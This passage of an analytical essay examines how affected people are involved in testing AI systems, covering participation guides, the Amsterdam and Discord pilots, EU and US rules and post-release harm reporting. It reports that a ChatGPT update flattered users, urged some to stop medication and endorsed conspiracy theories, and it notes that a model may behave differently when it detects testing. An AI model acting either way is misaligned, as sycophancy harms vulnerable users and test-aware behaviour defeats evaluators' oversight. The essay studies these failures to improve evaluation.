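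| Partnership on AI | The organiser, with help from community intermediaries | Sometimes a prototype, possibly under a confidentiality agreement | Not usually, because the developer sets the limits |

In all three guides, the organisation that wants to launch the system also chooses whom to consult. ECNL suggests six questions to guide that choice, including who is directly affected, who is indirectly affected and who has relevant experience. It distinguishes having a stake from having experience, much as Collins and Evans do. A welfare agency that answered these questions might think to consult claimants' relatives and volunteer advisers as well as claimants.

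Partnership on AI warns that open invitations tend to attract people with existing ties to the company, such as other technical professionals. It advises developers new to public engagement to look for atypical users instead of the average one. This is a sensible way to find faults concentrated in one group. An organiser could still avoid its harshest critics, so it would be better to let a claimants' organisation choose some of the testers.

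ECNL goes furthest on access, since it wants affected people to help decide what data a system needs. For instance, software that assesses the risk posed by airline passengers may use how far a person lives from the airport, which can indirectly reveal their ethnicity or social background. Partnership on AI is more worried about leaks, which it says can happen even under strict confidentiality agreements. Some secrecy before a launch is reasonable, but an agreement with no end date could stop a tester from warning anyone about a dangerous fault that the company knowingly leaves in place. A fairer agreement would end on launch day.

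Partnership on AI says that affected communities would ideally have the authority to reject harmful technology, but that they currently don't. It advises developers to decide in advance how much participants can realistically change, and warns that people may feel pressure to give only positive feedback. It also wants developers to have a clear procedure for responding if participants identify direct harms. The response could include withdrawing from the project.

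ECNL says that engagement is meaningful only if it has concrete results, up to "full discontinuation" if the risks cannot be reduced enough. Under its framework, the organiser still decides which suggestions to accept, but should explain why it rejected the others. Amsterdam would therefore have owed its Participation Council a fuller answer when the council asked it to abandon Smart Check, but could still have gone ahead.

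### Pilots in Amsterdam and at Discord

ECNL tested its framework in two pilots in 2023 and 2024. In one, the city of Amsterdam was developing a bicycle with cameras that recognise objects such as scaffolding and portable toilets. *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (ECNL, 2025) describes a survey of 862 residents, a focus group of about 40 and a panel of 15 that deliberately included critics of AI. The city set aside €30,000 for participation, and its tender required AI suppliers to help residents contribute.

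Residents' input led the city to change its rules for keeping data and adjust when, where and how often the vehicle scans. The city also adopted the panel's idea of adding lights and recognisable stickers. Some members of the focus group questioned whether the vehicle should exist. ECNL reports that the team allowed this discussion, but development continued. Participation added months to the usual timetable, and ECNL acknowledges a persistent impression that participation was slowing the work without improving the result.

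These changes are good evidence that residents had some influence, but they don't show that residents found errors. Someone can want the city to delete images sooner even if the engineers have made no mistake. Neither ECNL nor the city lists any faults that residents found but the technical team had missed.

A street experiment in July 2024 came closer to testing the design. Researchers watched passers-by react to the bicycle and found that many were not fully aware of what it did. A meeting could easily have missed this, because staff would already have explained the bicycle to everyone in the room. City of Amsterdam (2024) concluded that the bicycle needed more visible information, on the bicycle itself and online. Developers rarely involve people who, like these passers-by, are affected by a system without using it.

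ECNL and the city both say that participation increased trust. Neither gives measurements from before and after, and both were judging a project they had helped to run.

The other pilot concerned AI tools to detect bullying on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. Discord's *Designing safer player spaces with AI* describes six events with players, representatives of teenagers, human rights advocates and AI researchers. Participants explained that what sounds like aggression to an outsider may be friendly banter, and that teenagers' slang changes from week to week. Affected people could be expected to know this, but Discord's moderators may have known it already. Discord says it is reviewing the findings but doesn't name any product it changed because of them. ECNL says the company has promised to report such changes, and that the pilot was never meant to be an audit.

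ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* says that both pilots confirmed the value of involving people early, though neither compared early with late involvement. Early involvement plausibly helps because an idea is easier to change than a finished product, but people usually need something to test before they can find failures in it.

### What the law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain uses in banking and insurance. It does not cover a private employer that screens job applicants with AI. It probably covers software that helps decide who receives a benefit, but it may not cover a chatbot that only explains benefit rules.

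*Recital 96*, as published by the European Commission, explains that the organisation should use the assessment to identify the groups its system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, and what it will do if those risks materialise. The organisation should then notify the market surveillance authority. "Where appropriate", it "could involve" representatives of the affected groups. An agency whose system is likely to affect single parents would therefore have to identify them as an affected group, but it wouldn't have to consult them.

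The duty does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

The new date for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. It therefore includes the Article 27 assessment, which the European Commission's *Article 27* page places in the third section.

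The Omnibus also allows more organisations to process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This should make it easier to run statistical tests like the ones Amsterdam ran on Smart Check, but consulting the people who would be screened remains optional.

American federal policy also changed in 2025. A new administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January, and in April the Office of Management and Budget replaced its 2024 guidance for federal agencies with memorandum M-25-21. The 2024 guidance had directed agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about AI that could affect people's rights. The new memorandum directs them to consult end users and the public about "high-impact" AI. A caseworker who operates a screening tool is an end user, so an agency could consult its own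 staff and invite general comments without approaching anyone the tool scores. The memorandum covers only the government's own use of AI, so it doesn't apply to a company that releases a chatbot to the public.

### What AI laboratories do before a release

The leading laboratories rely mainly on expert evaluation. Anthropic describes using standard sets of test requests and red-teamers from inside and outside the company. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of its external red-teaming as an example of inviting predefined groups instead of opening the test to everyone affected. Microsoft involved disabled people in developing DisaBench, but that was a research project, not a condition for releasing a model.

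OpenAI's update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows what this sort of testing can miss. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It encouraged some people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, after many complaints on social media.

Dai and colleagues say that OpenAI couldn't identify the problem in advance, partly because people use ChatGPT in so many ways. But OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The standard tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it despite the testers' concerns.

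A community panel might have made the same mistake if OpenAI had only asked whether people liked the answers, because people like flattery. The panel would have been more useful if some members had managed a long-term illness and had asked the chatbot about stopping their medication. OpenAI later said it would consider letting volunteers try some models before launch, but volunteers who enjoy trying new software may not include many people who have managed a long-term illness.

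### What carries over from environmental models

Dai and colleagues point out that the affected population depends on the AI system. For a bank's loan software, it is the applicants, while for ChatGPT it may include users' families as well as the users. An agency that screens welfare applications could write to a random sample of past applicants, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no similar list of the people affected.

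However, general-purpose models often reach people through products with a narrower purpose. If a welfare agency builds a chatbot on a laboratory's model, the laboratory can test for hidden technical faults and the agency can invite claimants to test the chatbot. Each would test what it is well placed to understand. The EU's assessment duty fits this arrangement fairly well because it falls on the organisation that uses the system.

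This leaves out people who go directly to a general-purpose chatbot for advice about benefits or medicines. A laboratory can't assemble a panel that represents everyone, but it doesn't need one to find failures. It could identify the situations in which a bad answer would do the most harm and recruit people who have been in them. A representative sample of 200 users might include only one or two such people, so it would be less useful.

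AI systems also change more often than most environmental models. OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic update faster than a city could probably organise Data & Society's two sessions. Rykiel says that validation of an ecological model holds only for the context in which it took place, and by the same reasoning a panel's approval of one version of an AI system is weak evidence about the next.

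Developers can turn some of the panel's findings into reusable tests. If claimants find 30 valid failures, the agency can write several conversations based on each one and run them again whenever the model changes. This takes little work and doesn't require the claimants to come back. But if the developers keep adjusting the chatbot until it passes, the test becomes part of calibration, which is the problem Oreskes and colleagues described in hydrology. The agency should withhold some of the conversations from the developers, and invite new testers when the benefit rules change or the chatbot takes on a new task.

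A general-purpose model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even when the testers are claimants. A simple scoring formula like Smart Check's doesn't have this problem because it gives the same application the same score in a test as in real use.

The interview methods used near Madrid are easier to reuse. Evaluators can also copy York's council, which placed monitors where residents disagreed with the model. When claimants dispute an answer, the agency can check it against the benefit rules or try the procedure the chatbot described.

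### Collecting reports after release

Dai and colleagues propose a different way to learn from affected people, which they call "aggregated individual reporting". Anyone who thinks a system has harmed them would submit a report. The organisation running the scheme would look for patterns in the reports over time and act when it found a serious one. As far as the researchers know, no public scheme of this kind is in mainstream use for AI.

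Their model is the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation, but only a later analysis of the reports showed that the added risk was largely confined to younger men. Similarly, feedback from hospital staff suggested that AI software that writes up medical appointments tended to make mistakes about medicines that patients have to take on a schedule.

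Combining reports can reveal failures that nobody can see from their own case. Suppose 1,000 carers and 9,000 other people use a benefits agency's chatbot, and it misleads 100 of the carers (10%) and 180 of the others (2%). If 5% of the people misled send a report, the agency receives five reports from carers and nine from everyone else. Carers are 10% of users but account for 36% of the reports, which gives the agency a reason to investigate.

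This depends on how willing people are to report. If only 1% of the misled carers report, the agency will receive one report from a carer and nine from other people. Carers will then account for 10% of reports, the same as their share of users, and the reports will no longer show the pattern. Dai and colleagues recognise that groups report at different rates, that people may submit false reports to manipulate the results, and that a developer may ignore what the reports show.

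People also can't report a failure they haven't noticed. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 American students to report on their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks. The researchers analysed 194 conversations, which the students rated 4.19 out of 5 for satisfaction on average, yet in 45 of these conversations (23%) ChatGPT had failed to do what the student wanted. One student gave a conversation 4 out of 5 while noting that about 10% of the answers were inaccurate.

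The true failure rate could be higher or lower, because the students chose which conversations to submit. Even so, an agency testing a system before launch should ask claimants what they were trying to do and whether they managed it, since a satisfaction score alone can hide many failures.

Some harms happen the first time a person encounters a system, which is the strongest argument against relying on reports. A blind person who follows a system's advice to touch a hot pan gets burned before they can report it. Other people may never learn that a system was involved. Partnership on AI gives the example of a customer who contacts a support service without realising that AI is making decisions about their case. A rejected tenant may not realise that AI was involved either.

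A rough formula shows how many people a reporting scheme allows a system to harm before anyone acts:

people harmed before action = reports needed / share of harmed people who report

If an agency investigates after five reports and 5% of harmed people report, about 100 people will have been harmed before it investigates. A failure that harms one user in 1,000 will harm 100 people in ten days if the chatbot has 10,000 users a day, and in nearly three years if it has 100. Launching slowly doesn't by itself reduce the number harmed before the fifth report, but it limits how many more are harmed while the agency works on a fix.

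An agency can reduce the number of people harmed before it learns of a failure by contacting the first users itself. If it phones everyone who used the chatbot in the first month, and half of those who were harmed say so, it will hear of five cases after about ten people have been harmed. That may be acceptable if those people only need to correct a form and a small panel would probably have missed the failure. But an agency should test with affected people before launch for failures as serious as the loss of a home, because ten such cases would be unacceptable.
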